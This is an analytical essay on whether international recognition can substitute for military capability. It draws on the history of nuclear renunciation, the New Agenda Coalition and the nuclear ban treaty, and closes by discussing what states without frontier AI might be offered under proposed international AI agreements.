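The disarmament campaigner Rebecca Johnson calls the claim that disarmament led to Gaddafi's death a "baseless lesson". She seems right about the history, because a revolt at home started his fall and he never had a bomb to deter anyone with. But North Korea can still use the claim in negotiations as a respectable reason to refuse to hand over its weapons before it receives anything. American officials strengthened that argument in 2018 by using Gaddafi's death as a threat.

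## Renouncing states against the nuclear-armed states

North Korea points to Libya to justify keeping its nuclear weapons. Several states that gave up nuclear programmes instead cite their own history to press the nuclear-armed states to disarm. Some of the governments they criticise had encouraged them to give up nuclear weapons.

In *International Relations and Cooperation participates in 11th Review Conference* (2026), the South African government attributes its "moral leadership" on disarmament to the voluntary destruction of its own bombs. The same statement quotes Xolisa Mabhongo, who led South Africa's delegation to the 2026 NPT review conference, as telling the conference that the nuclear powers' plans to modernise their arsenals contradict their promise to negotiate in good faith.

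### Why a renouncing state is hard to answer

Any government can complain that the NPT lets five states keep weapons it forbids to everyone else, but the complaint is more convincing from a state that gave up its own. India made it for thirty years while staying outside the treaty, and when it tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, critics could say that the principle had been an excuse for a bomb. South Africa doesn't arouse that suspicion, because it had six bombs and destroyed them. It can demand that others accept the restraint it has already accepted, and it can cite its own experience if anyone says that disarmament is impractical.

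The nuclear powers can reply that South Africa gave up a small arsenal after the threat to it had mostly passed, whereas the United States and Russia each have thousands of warheads and still worry about the other's. South Africa's example is good evidence that a state can dismantle nuclear weapons and satisfy inspectors, but much weaker evidence that a state with nuclear-armed rivals could safely do so.

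A state that renounces nuclear weapons also loses the leverage that Sweden had in the 1960s. It can embarrass the nuclear powers, vote against them or refuse them smaller favours, but it can't threaten much more.

### The New Agenda Coalition

Eight foreign ministers called for a new disarmament agenda in a joint declaration on 9 June 1998. They came from South Africa, Sweden, Brazil, Mexico, Ireland, New Zealand, Slovenia and Egypt. Slovenia soon left, and the other seven became known as the New Agenda Coalition. India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons the month before, but Ireland's foreign minister, David Andrews, said he had already been working on the idea for months with New Zealand, Sweden and South Africa.

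The declaration asked the five nuclear-weapon states, along with India, Israel and Pakistan, to commit clearly to eliminating their weapons. It set no timetable but proposed immediate steps, such as taking missiles off high alert. A glossary published with it in Disarmament Diplomacy's *8-State Call for New Nuclear Disarmament Agenda* (1998) is blunter, saying that most states had held back from nuclear weapons on the understanding that the five would disarm rapidly, and that the five were "clearly in default".

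Brazil, Egypt, South Africa and Sweden are on Prosser's list of states that reversed their nuclear ambitions, but Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand are not. In 1958 Ireland had started the diplomacy that led to the NPT, so a country evidently didn't need to have renounced nuclear weapons to be a credible critic. Still, the members that had renounced them made the group harder to dismiss as countries that had never faced the choice. The glossary cited South Africa and Ukraine as examples for India, Israel and Pakistan to follow. Brazil had not yet joined the NPT when it signed a declaration urging every state to do so; it joined three months later.

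The coalition then took its demands to the UN General Assembly, which adopted the coalition's second resolution on 1 December 1999. The vote was 111 to 13, with 39 abstentions, according to the official record (UN General Assembly, 1999), though Du Preez gives 114 in favour. Of the eight states that had nuclear weapons at the time, seven voted against and China abstained.

Opponents had argued the year before that the resolution would undermine the NPT and that the nuclear powers should decide how quickly to disarm. New Zealand's ambassador, Clive Pearson, answered that in a treaty based on mutual obligations "no one group of states" could set the pace. The French ambassador called the resolution "dangerous" and accused its sponsors of speaking with a forked tongue. Mexico's representative replied that France was free to vote against the resolution but not to insult its sponsors.

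Johnson (1999), in *UN First Committee seeks a new agenda on disarmament*, also describes the pressure on American allies. Canada, the Netherlands and Japan came close to voting in favour, but no NATO member wanted to be the first to do so, and most abstained. Britain lobbied less than it had in 1998, because the resolution resembled the governing Labour Party's own policy and activists at home were watching. The coalition seems to have had the most effect on governments that already partly agreed with it.

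### Thirteen steps and an undertaking

The coalition had its greatest success at the NPT review conference of May 2000, where the five nuclear-weapon states agreed to thirteen "practical steps" towards disarmament. These included bringing the test ban into force, negotiating a ban on producing weapons material, making arms cuts irreversible, and keeping the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. The five also gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals.

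That phrase came from the coalition's 1999 resolution, but the resolution's text, as published by the UN General Assembly, asked for "speedy and total elimination" and an accelerated process of negotiations. The version agreed in 2000 left out "speedy" and, like Article VI of the NPT, made a promise without setting a deadline.

Du Preez, who was a South African delegate, thinks that people who credit the coalition with this result overlook several other contributors. The leaders of the American delegation chose to engage with the coalition and look for goals they could accept. The conference president, Algeria's Abdallah Baali, took no part in the talks but kept them private. A Norwegian diplomat, Steffen Kongstad, moderated them tactfully while quietly promoting his own delegation's aims. The coalition therefore owed part of its success to Norway, a NATO member that had abstained on its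 resolution.

Du Preez also stresses the support of the Non-Aligned Movement, whose members and observers supplied nearly all the votes for the 1999 resolution. He names only Ireland, New Zealand and Sweden as exceptions, but Austria and Liechtenstein also voted in favour, according to the Assembly's record. The movement had been less supportive at its September 1998 summit, where its leaders only "took note" of the coalition's declaration (Non-Aligned Movement (1998)), even though South Africa was the host.

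The UN General Assembly adopted the coalition's next resolution in November 2000 by 154 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions (*Towards a nuclear-weapon-free world*, 2000). But most of the steps were not carried out. The United States left the missile defence treaty in 2002, the test ban treaty has still not entered into force, and governments have not begun negotiating a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons. The American and Russian arsenals kept shrinking for years, mainly under agreements between the two countries. The last of these, New START, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

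Critics can still quote the undertaking. In its 2026 statement, South Africa reminded the nuclear powers that they had committed at earlier review conferences to eliminate their arsenals. The coalition, which Sweden left in 2013, has made less use of the undertaking. Du Preez thinks the group is still credible but "seems to have lost its vision" because its members now follow their separate geopolitical ties. He calls relations between middle powers and the nuclear-weapon states "poisonous".

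### A treaty the nuclear powers stayed out of

The campaign for a ban on nuclear weapons began by shifting discussion to what a nuclear explosion would do to people and whether hospitals and relief agencies could cope. Governments discussed these questions at conferences in Oslo in March 2013, Nayarit in Mexico in February 2014 and Vienna in December 2014. A country can have an informed view on them without having nuclear weapons or nuclear-armed allies. The five recognised nuclear powers stayed away from the first two conferences, and the United States and Britain attended the third.

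By 2016, 127 states had endorsed a pledge to work to "stigmatise, prohibit, and eliminate" nuclear weapons, according to *South Africa*, a page by ICAN, which won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize for its campaign to ban them. South Africa and Brazil, with Austria, Ireland, Mexico and Nigeria, formed the core group that brought about the treaty negotiations. On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. None of the nuclear-armed states took part.

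The ban treaty forbids its members to develop, test, produce, acquire, possess or stockpile nuclear weapons, or to use or threaten to use them. Members also may not help others do these things or allow foreign nuclear weapons on their territory. These terms go somewhat further than those of the club that Östen Undén proposed for Sweden in 1961. Unlike the NPT, the ban treaty has only one class of member, so a state that keeps its arsenal can't belong in good standing.

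Article 4 of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons gives a nuclear-armed state two ways to join. It can destroy its weapons first and then let an international authority verify that its programme has ended for good. South Africa joined the NPT in much this way, destroying its bombs before inspectors arrived. Or it can join with its weapons, take them out of service at once and destroy them under an agreed plan. In 2022 the members set a ten-year limit for destroying them, with a possible extension. No state has used either route, so nobody knows how well the verification would work.

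The treaty also requires each new member to declare whether it has ever had nuclear weapons. South Africa did so in February 2021, a month after the treaty entered into force. Its renunciation had been public for almost thirty years by then, but the declaration made it part of the treaty's record.

According to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026), the treaty had 75 members in November 2026 and another 26 states had signed it, together a majority of the world's countries. Like Sweden, Switzerland voted to adopt the treaty in 2017 but then held back, and its government decided in 2018 not to sign for the time being.

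### Two conferences in 2026

On the first day of the NPT review conference that failed in May 2026, the United States led a long objection to Iran's nomination as one of 35 vice-presidents, a post that Arms Control Today calls largely ceremonial. Four weeks later, the conference president, Do Hung Viet, decided not to put the eight-page final draft to the delegates because he could see that they would not all accept it.

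He gave several reasons but singled out a sentence saying that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats who spoke anonymously said the American delegation insisted on including it. Iran rejected the sentence and also objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

The ban treaty's first review conference, held in New York from 30 November to 4 December with Mabhongo as president, went more smoothly. He told delegates that it "defies credibility" to think states could keep nuclear weapons forever and never use them. The New Agenda declaration of 1998 had quoted almost the same sentence from an Australian-sponsored commission, so South African diplomats had been using the argument for 28 years.

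Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that the members adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus. They agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. Jiji Press' *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) quotes the declaration's attack on "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence". In the declaration, the members also express alarm at new weapons, growing reliance on nuclear arms and talk that makes their spread seem normal (Kawasaki (2026), in *核兵器の禁止から廃絶へ*).

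Agreement was easier in December because every member had already rejected nuclear weapons. The NPT conference had to satisfy Iran, the United States and Russia at once, while the meeting Mabhongo chaired included none of the states that would have to disarm.

### Whether the ban does any good or harm

On the day the treaty was adopted, the United States, Britain and France said they would never join it. They argued that it would not eliminate a single weapon and was incompatible with nuclear deterrence, which they credited with keeping the peace in Europe and north-east Asia. In 2018 all five recognised nuclear powers added that the treaty contradicted the NPT and might undermine it.

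Critics of the nuclear ban have been right about the arsenals so far. The world still has more than 12,000 warheads, and the president of the General Assembly told the December conference that the number was likely to grow. Supporters reply that the ban works slowly, by making the weapons shameful, as the 1997 landmine treaty did when it influenced even some countries that never joined. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left that treaty in 2025 and 2026 because they feared Russia. If stigma fades when a country feels threatened, it would do little to restrain nuclear weapons.

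South Africa told negotiators of the 2017 nuclear ban treaty that it was "illogical" to call nuclear weapons indispensable for the security of some states but not for others. The complaint about a double standard is fair, but it doesn't prove that deterrence fails, because the weapons might protect the states that have them and still make the world more dangerous if they spread. Defenders of deterrence also worry that the ban puts pressure only on democracies, where campaigners can organise freely, but there is little sign of damage. Sweden considered the treaty, refused to sign, and has since joined NATO's nuclear exercises.

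The charge that the ban harms the NPT is the least convincing. The ban's supporters see it as a way to carry out Article VI, and they have remained in the NPT. The known disputes behind the last three failed review conferences were about other matters. In 2015, two years before the ban treaty existed, the United States objected to a plan for a conference on a Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022, Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it was occupying.

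Critics have a better case on inspections. The ban treaty obliges members to keep the safeguards they already have but doesn't require an Additional Protocol. The negotiating states could have asked for one, which would have answered some doubts about how seriously they took verification. But Brazil, which belonged to the core group, refuses to accept the protocol itself.

### What critics cost the states that honour them

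The nuclear powers helped to build up South Africa's role, though they did not create most of the roles that their critics hold. Washington praised South Africa's disarmament and welcomed its help at the 1995 conference that made the NPT permanent. Du Preez says that the success of that conference led to the New Agenda Coalition. Within three years, South Africa was demanding that the nuclear powers disarm, using a reputation it had earned partly by helping them. Their earlier praise for its judgment made it hard for them to dismiss the demand as naive.

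Not every renouncing state that gains recognition criticizes the nuclear-armed states. Argentina, Ukraine and Kazakhstan all abstained in the 1999 vote. Argentina had become a major non-NATO ally of the United States nearly two years earlier, and Ukraine and Kazakhstan had received American money to dismantle their Soviet weapons. Governments that depend on a nuclear-armed state may prefer not to annoy it, but three countries are too few to establish this, and Kazakhstan later joined the ban treaty. Libya voted for the resolution while it was secretly buying enrichment equipment, so a vote for disarmament is poor evidence of good intentions.

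The consequences for the nuclear powers have been modest. They have lost votes, been criticized in speeches and given an undertaking that others now quote against them, but the critics have not forced them to give up any warheads. A government that wants to prevent another country from getting the bomb could reasonably accept these consequences, and might even prefer a critic inside the treaty to a nuclear-armed state outside it.

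Criticism from a renouncing state has greater consequences when that state can also withhold cooperation. Brazil justifies its refusal of the Additional Protocol by citing the nuclear powers' failure to disarm, and the refusal leaves inspectors with less access to a country that enriches uranium. Giving Brazil a more prestigious office would not remove that argument, and would give its diplomats a better place to make it.

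## Whether recognition can replace capability

A grander office would probably not persuade Brazil to accept the Additional Protocol, yet Sweden's disarmament role does seem to have made it easier for Swedes to drop the bomb. Single cases like these can't settle whether recognition can stand in for a military capability in general. For that, all of the following would have to be true:

1. Governments want status for reasons apart from security.
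2. They can get it by more than one route, so a role can supply some of what a weapon would have.
3. Other governments can grant it credibly.
4. It matters enough to change a decision about weapons.
5. It lasts.

Political scientists have gathered a good deal of data on whether states want status and how they get it. The rest of the argument depends mostly on case histories.

### Wanting status and wanting safety

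If status motivates governments, those that get less of it than they expect should behave differently. *Status Deficits and War* (Renshon 2016) tested this by measuring status from the network of diplomatic ties between states. A state has a status deficit when it ranks lower than its material power would lead it to expect. Such states were more likely to start wars and smaller military disputes. Renshon also used an algorithm to group states with close ties, and found that deficits relative to a state's own group mattered particularly, so governments apparently compare themselves with their peers more than with the whole world.

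Renshon also found that states that started conflicts gained status over the following five and ten years, as did states that won them. This result is less encouraging for anyone who hopes to replace weapons with honours.

Critics doubt that this research fully separates status from power. In *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 23*, by Levy, Barnhart and colleagues (2019), Robert Trager points out that a dissatisfied state is by definition one with more power than status, so its power might explain some of what Renshon attributes to dissatisfaction. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Sazonov, warned that if Russia failed to protect Serbia, it would "have to take second place among the Powers". Renshon reads this as a worry about status. Jack Levy, in the same roundtable, thinks Russia's leaders feared for the balance of power, and notes that Sazonov said little about status or honour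 in his report to the tsar the next day. The South African officials who wrote about their country's rightful place may also have been concerned with power rather than status.

Small states offer a somewhat cleaner test. Wohlforth, de Carvalho and colleagues (2017), in *Moral authority and status in International Relations*, study Norway partly because a great power's status is hard to separate from its reputation and security. Norway mediated in Sri Lanka even though this could not make it much safer. Its ministers still found the resulting status useful. Knut Vollebæk, a former foreign minister, recalled that helping the Americans in Haiti gave him a chance to talk to them about other things, such as salmon. Governments almost certainly want status, but seldom only for its own sake.

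### The charge that prestige is an illusion

*The Illusion of International Prestige* (Mercer, 2017) argues that states seek prestige they cannot have. Policymakers judge their own state's prestige by how proud or ashamed they feel, not by analysis. They tend to explain other states' behaviour in ways that earn those states no respect. Each government can therefore believe that others admire it when they don't. Mercer's evidence comes from the South African War, which Britain fought against two Boer republics from 1899 to 1902.

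Observers can easily find reasons to admire a state less for renouncing nuclear weapons. They can say that Sweden counted on American protection, that South Africa had lost its enemy and that Ukraine couldn't fire its missiles. Each of these explanations is at least partly right.

Ward (2023) replies with three kinds of data in the working paper *International Status and National Pride*. In surveys from many countries, people were more likely to express strong national pride if their country ranked high by its diplomatic ties or had recently risen. Americans who thought their country's position in the world had weakened were less proud of how things were going at home. In two experiments, Americans who read that their country's status was declining reported less pride than those who read that it was stable or rising.

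Ward concedes that each kind of evidence is imperfect, but together they suggest that a country's standing is more than a feeling its leader has. They don't resolve Mercer's harder claim, because Ward measured how citizens feel about their own country, while Mercer doubts that foreigners admire it.

Formal offices are a better reply. A government with a seat on the IAEA's Board has a vote, which it can use whether or not others respect it. A government that mistakes its own pride for the world's respect might also give up a weapon in exchange for an honour. But officials eventually notice how others treat them, and Libya's were complaining within a few years.

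### More than one route

Wohlforth and colleagues argue that status depends on at least two things, power and moral authority, so a state with little power can seek moral authority instead. It can act on principle, help keep the international order running, or help the leading power. Norway did all three when it sent a field hospital to the Korean War.

Peace diplomacy can quickly bring a state attention from other governments. Jan Petersen, a conservative who had criticised Norway's peace diplomacy, became foreign minister in 2001 and found that the British foreign secretary and Colin Powell both wanted to talk to him about Sri Lanka. "Peace processes make us interesting," he said the following year.

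Norway is only one country, however, and three of the four researchers worked at a Norwegian institute. They acknowledge that peace work may have done more for Norwegians' self-image than for Norway's status abroad, which is close to Mercer's point. Norway was also lucky that Alfred Nobel chose a Norwegian committee to award his peace prize. A state with a short record of good works, such as Montenegro, would find the strategy harder to copy.

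Statistical work on embassies is more discouraging. Duque (2018), in *Recognizing International Status*, treats the opening of an embassy as an act of recognition and asks what predicts it. States that already have recognition attract more, and states tend to recognise those that resemble them. Wealth and military strength do not directly drive this pattern. Duque (2025), in *The Making of International Status*, traces the pattern to the nineteenth century, when European empires distinguished "civilized" states from all others. According to PRIO, Duque finds that states rarely raise their status by developing nuclear weapons or adopting Western-inspired human rights conventions.

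Nuclear weapons look like a poor way to gain status, but good behaviour may not be much better. However, the number of embassies a country hosts is a coarse measure of status. No government would open an embassy in Stockholm because it admired Sweden's work in seismology, so a country could have a real reputation among disarmament diplomats without hosting more embassies.

*Norms, Behavioral Compliance, and Status Attribution in International Politics* (Miller, Cramer and colleagues, 2015) compared states' status with their compliance on six norms: transferring resources, multilateralism, economic liberalism, democracy, human rights and settling disputes peacefully. States that complied had higher status, but only where the norm was uncontested worldwide. The study did not cover non-proliferation. If the same pattern holds there, a state should get more credit for staying non-nuclear, which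 nearly every government approves of, than for joining the ban treaty, which many oppose. However, staying non-nuclear is too common to bring much distinction.

A substitute role may also have less prestige to replace than people assume. *The Myth of Nuclear Prestige* (Bustamante 2026) argues that the international community never collectively accepted nuclear weapons as a status symbol, because many states opposed them and the superpowers sent conflicting messages about what they meant. The evidence is a history of the argument from 1945 to 1968 and an analysis of the language of UN General Debate speeches from 1946 to 2020. But one would expect governments to disapprove of the bomb in UN speeches, whatever they thought in private. A leader can also want a symbol that most of the world dislikes, as long as the states he wants to join have it.

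The most useful study for this argument would directly compare capability and recognition as routes to status. *Nuclear Proliferation and the Quest for Prestige* (Park and Goulart, 2020) proposes such a comparison. It asks whether acquiring sensitive nuclear technology raises a state's status, and whether a state that already has the technology can gain more by cooperating with the non-proliferation regime and becoming known as a responsible custodian. The abstract does not report an answer to either question.

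### The grantors' problem

An honour that is easy to give is weak evidence of what the giver thinks. In October 2011 President Obama told Norway's prime minister that his country "punches above its weight". Wohlforth and colleagues count this as real recognition, but they also list Denmark, the Netherlands, Ireland and the Philippines among the countries that received the same compliment. Obama went on to praise Norway's pilots, who had just taken part in the bombing of Libya, so he was not thinking mainly of the country's peacemaking.

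An honour is more convincing when the government granting it gives something up, but governments are reluctant to do this. *Status, stratified rights, and accommodation in international relations* suggests that they may be anxious about their own position, have other interests that conflict with the rights the newcomer claims, or fear that accepting the claim would undermine ideas that support order at home and abroad. Its example is the United States, which denied Japan equal status in the decades before the Second World War. Treating Japan as an equal would have been awkward because US law barred Japanese immigrants.

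Recipients also have to guess how sincere an honour is. *The Architecture of Recognition* (Acevedo Ossa, 2026) separates what governments believe about another state's rank from what they express, since they can have strategic or emotional reasons to exaggerate or withhold respect. It proposes that governments recognise states they consider both competent and well-meaning, especially members of their own group, and examines this through the co-sponsorship of UN draft resolutions and interviews with diplomats in New York. If this is right, a state that gives up a weapon may get less credit than a friendlier state that never had one.

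No one has established what states would have to give up to grant others recognition. Steven Ward has said, in a summary published by the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, that it is impossible to tell what American accommodation of China's status ambitions should look like or what the United States might have to give up for it.

Honours are also positional goods, so giving them to many states makes each one worth less. It is better for different states to have different roles. Wohlforth and colleagues describe something like this among smaller powers, with the Netherlands known for international law and Switzerland for its work as a third party.

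It also matters who gives the recognition. The *Forum on Recognition in Foreign Policy (Analysis) and (The Study of) Diplomacy* includes the argument that South Africa seeks recognition mainly in its African neighbourhood, not as a great power in the wider world. Praise from Washington matters less to such a government and may embarrass it.

### What else changed at the same time

Even if states want status and others can supply it, something else may have caused the renunciations. Prosser quotes the nuclear policy expert Ariel Levite, who says that reversals come from a combination of factors that varies by case and over time. Security, foreign pressure, cost and regimes all changed around the time governments gave up their programmes. South Africa's war in Angola ended, civilians replaced the generals in Argentina and Brazil, and Libya needed relief from sanctions. With eight states and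 at least five overlapping explanations, no statistical method could isolate the effect of status.

Selection is also a problem, because the states that accept honours may be the ones that wanted the weapon least. Most Swedes, for example, had already turned against the bomb. Mattiacci and Jones model nuclear programmes as a series of phases that a state can enter and leave, and find that reversal is more likely when a state has latency, meaning the technology to build a weapon without having built one. A latent state can restart with little effort, so it risks less by stopping.

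Mattiacci and Jones also find that the non-proliferation regime discourages states from starting weapons programmes but makes states that already have one less likely to give it up. A plausible reason is that the regime deters less committed governments, so those that start programmes are more determined. If so, the easy successes of the 1960s and 1970s are a poor guide to what honours could achieve today.

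Private documents written before a decision are the best available evidence that status influenced it. But neither South Africa's 1988 memorandum nor Italy's 1968 memo shows that status alone changed a decision about weapons.

Research on inducements in general is more positive. *Nuclear Bargaining* (Reardon, 2010) compares American efforts to stop nuclear programmes in North Korea, South Korea and Libya. Inducements worked in all three countries, while sanctions worked only against South Korea, an ally. Against the two adversaries, threats and sanctions led to escalation. Reardon argues that inducements and sanctions work when they strengthen people inside the country who already favour compliance.

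The number of successes depends on how success is defined. Reardon counts the 1994 Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two reactors, but North Korea tested a bomb twelve years later. In Libya's case, Jentleson and Whytock give sanctions more of the credit. Part of that disagreement is about labels, since lifting sanctions is an inducement that can be offered only after sanctions have been imposed. Most of what states received in these bargains was material, so Reardon's results support offering inducements but don't show that honours would work as well.

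Timing may matter as much as the size of the offer. In *Atomic Inducements*, Volpe (2017) argues that the United States can use inducements to persuade a state to give up enrichment and reprocessing only at the earliest stage, before the state has built expensive facilities it can bargain with. Volpe thinks inducements might work with Saudi Arabia or Jordan but not with Japan or South Korea.

This does not necessarily contradict the finding that latent states reverse more readily, because the two studies concern different sacrifices. Argentina and Brazil could give up their military options fairly easily because they kept their enrichment plants. Volpe's inducements are meant to stop states from having such plants at all. They also create moral hazard, because a government that sees others rewarded for stopping has a reason to start a program of its own.

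### India's exemption

On 6 September 2008 the 45 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed by consensus to exempt India from the group's rule on full safeguards, so that their companies could conduct nuclear trade with India. Exporting countries had formed the group in response to India's nuclear test in 1974.

In return, India promised to separate its civil and military plants, put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards, sign an Additional Protocol and continue its voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests. But it kept its weapons and could still make material for more in the plants outside safeguards. Ten years earlier, the United States had imposed sanctions on India for testing nuclear weapons.

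Supporters of India's exemption could say that India was not going to disarm anyway, and that inspectors would now see more of its programme. The exemption also does not show that defiance is generally rewarded. Pakistan tested in the same month as India and has never received an exemption, although China has kept selling it reactors. India had a large economy, a democratic government and a place in American plans to balance China. Duque's work would predict that established powers find such a state easier to recognise.

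India's exemption still lowered the value of what other states had earned. Argentina and Brazil had opened all their nuclear material to inspection, and the right to buy foreign reactors was part of what they got in return. Once India could buy reactors too, that right no longer distinguished the states that had accepted full inspection. A government deciding whether to renounce nuclear weapons would notice that a large and useful country might get both the weapons and the trade if it waited long enough.

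India's recognition is still incomplete, as China objected when India applied to join the suppliers' group in 2016. It is also unclear when dealing with a nuclear-armed state amounts to recognising it. In *Toward a Nuclear Recognition Threshold*, Mishra (2020) asks whether President Trump's willingness to meet Kim Jong Un amounted to accepting North Korea as a nuclear state alongside India, Pakistan and Israel, and finds no clear answer in international law.

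The rewards for giving up nuclear weapons don't reliably last. Libya's readmission to international diplomacy lasted little more than seven years, and South Africa's disarmament did not prevent its exclusion from the G20 summit. If recognition attracts more recognition, as Duque finds, states that start with little of it benefit least. As the scientists who could rebuild a weapon retire, a government can permanently lose that option in exchange for recognition that other states can quickly withdraw.

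### Standing borrowed from the weapon

Some of a renouncing state's standing may come from the capability it gave up. Luxembourg gets no credit for not building a bomb, whereas South Africa bases its claim to moral leadership on the weapons it destroyed. Sweden had leverage because it could still build them. On this view, recognition doesn't replace capability, because states gain recognition by drawing on the capability they had or still have, and they can't do so indefinitely.

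Having been able to build the bomb adds to a state's credit, but it isn't necessary. Many respected states, including Ireland and Mexico, never built anything alarming. The Norwegian peace activist Halvdan Koht argued in the early 1900s that being small was an advantage, since nobody suspects a small state of seeking power. If the capability were necessary, the result would be unfortunate for policy, because the surest way for a state to earn recognition for restraint would be to build something alarming first.

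### Where the argument holds

Recognition is most likely to replace capability in a state that already feels fairly safe or trusts someone else to protect it. Otherwise the government needs a security arrangement first, and may see an honour offered instead as an insult. Any role offered as recognition also has to extend to the people who would lose the weapon, not only to diplomats.

The role should carry rights or regular work, so that it is worth having even if Mercer is right about admiration. It should depend on many governments rather than one, and few comparable states should hold it. It loses much of its value if a rival can get the same role while keeping its weapons. The offer has to come early, before the state has built much that it would be reluctant to give up, but it should not reward other states for starting programmes of their own.

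## What states without frontier AI could be offered

An agreement to limit frontier AI could offer roles early, because few of the states it would restrict have built anything near the frontier. The leading developers are mostly in the United States and China. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) covers jurisdictions, including the European Union, that have to govern AI models built elsewhere. It counts a jurisdiction as having no frontier developer if no company headquartered there had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations by the end of July 2026. The compute threshold comes from a Californian safety law.

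France and Canada come closest to having frontier AI. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train general-purpose models, but outside estimates put them below the frontier. Britain is harder to classify because Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. Nearly all other countries are excluded states, meaning they can't build frontier AI or would be asked not to under an agreement.

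### What an agreement might ask of them

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt work towards superintelligence (AI much more capable than people at every mental task). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Within 120 days, each member would have to move its larger groups of AI chips into declared facilities open to inspection. This would apply to any group with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Members would also have to restrict some AI research.

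The limit of 10²⁴ is a hundredth of the threshold that Schwab and colleagues use to identify frontier developers, so it would bind countries nowhere near the frontier. In Switzerland, a public consortium has trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Switzerland has thus created a role for itself, as Sweden once did in disarmament. But a rough estimate from the model's size suggests that training it took several times the computation the draft would allow, so a successor would need a special exemption.

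How much excluded states could reasonably expect in return depends heavily on whether the leading powers would also stop developing frontier AI. Under this draft they would, so the United States and China would give up the most and excluded states would fall no further behind. Under an agreement closer to the NPT, a few states would continue development, and the others would fall further behind every year and could expect much more in return.

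*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) describes an international agency that would check whether countries regulate frontier AI properly. Only countries that passed could import the most advanced chips. A project led by the United States and open to its allies could carry out the largest training runs.

Other proposals cover excluded states in less detail. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that NATO's members and China sign first and then press others to join. Sweden would therefore be a founding member, while Brazil, India and Japan would join later, under pressure. An essay described in Axios' *First look* (2026) recommends a deal among all major world powers, with a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China.

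### What the proposals offer in return

None of these proposals appears to offer status as such, or to promise excluded states a fixed share of the revenue from AI. Scher and colleagues suggest offering states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses to encourage them to join, and using economic sanctions where that is not enough. The main incentive in Belfield's proposal is access to chips, though the proposed agency would also promote research and share benefits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews earlier ideas, including joint laboratories, sharing AI resources and technology with states behind the frontier, and restricting trade in AI products with states that lack a certificate of compliance.

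Some of these benefits could also bring status. A country that hosted a joint laboratory, for example, would gain some standing. But a negotiator who wanted to offer recognition would have to add it to these benefits, and the draft by Scher and colleagues leaves little room for that.

The United States and China would be the only founding members of its governing council, which would act by consensus. The council could invite states of its choosing to its discussions and show them sensitive information. States outside the council would attend a review conference every three years and could propose amendments, but the council would be free to ignore their proposals. An amendment would take effect once the council's members agreed to it, whereas amending the NPT takes a majority of all its parties.

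Scher and colleagues write that their council "emulates the NPT's Board of Governors", by which they must mean the IAEA's. The resemblance is slight, because other governments elect 22 of that board's 35 members. They want a small council because no agreement could work without the United States and China, and because a council with few members could change the rules quickly as the technology changed. They expect that states with significant power or particular leverage over AI might join, and they leave the membership to negotiation.

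Inspection could cause more resentment than the council would. Any training run above 10²² operations, in any member country, would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. The developer would also have to let the agreement's technical staff examine its code and data. Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see its centrifuges, so it is unlikely to welcome these inspections.

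### The roles that already exist

Governments have meanwhile created several international roles in AI that don't depend on any limit.

| Role | Who sits | Who chooses | Power | Nearest nuclear role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts, in a personal capacity | The Secretary-General recommends them and the General Assembly appoints them | Writes an annual report | Sweden's seismologists in Geneva |
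| UN Global Dialogue | Governments, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs | The president of the General Assembly picks the co-chairs | Discussion only | President of an NPT review conference |
| Network of AI institutes | State bodies that test AI models | The member governments | Shared testing methods, with little legal force | Inspector |
| AI summits | One host or pair of hosts at a time | Governments volunteer and others agree | Venue and agenda | Switzerland as host |
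| Manchester Compact | G20 governments, if they agree | Britain proposed it | None yet | Sweden's campaign for disarmament |

The UN panel is the easiest of these for a small state to enter. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that its members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates. A list from the research institute IISD includes nominees from Latvia, Senegal, Uganda, and Saint Kitts and Nevis, and two from the United States. By comparison, a state normally needs a nuclear industry to hold a designated seat on the IAEA's board.

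Because the experts serve in a personal capacity, their governments can't instruct them or claim the seat. Governments still care who is appointed. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) records that Ukraine abstained in the February 2026 vote and objected to the expert Russia nominated. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, called for "fair inclusion of developing countries". The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against it, calling the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Because one of the two leading AI powers rejects the panel, recognition from it is therefore worth less than it might be.

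The same resolution created the Global Dialogue, where the panel presents its report. The UN scheduled the Dialogue's first full session for Geneva in July 2026 and plans another in New York in 2027 (United Nations). El Salvador and Estonia hold visible offices in the Dialogue although neither is a power in AI, so a state evidently doesn't need the technology to get one. Viet Nam similarly presided over the 2026 NPT conference without having nuclear weapons. In both cases, the office gives the state little control over the outcome.

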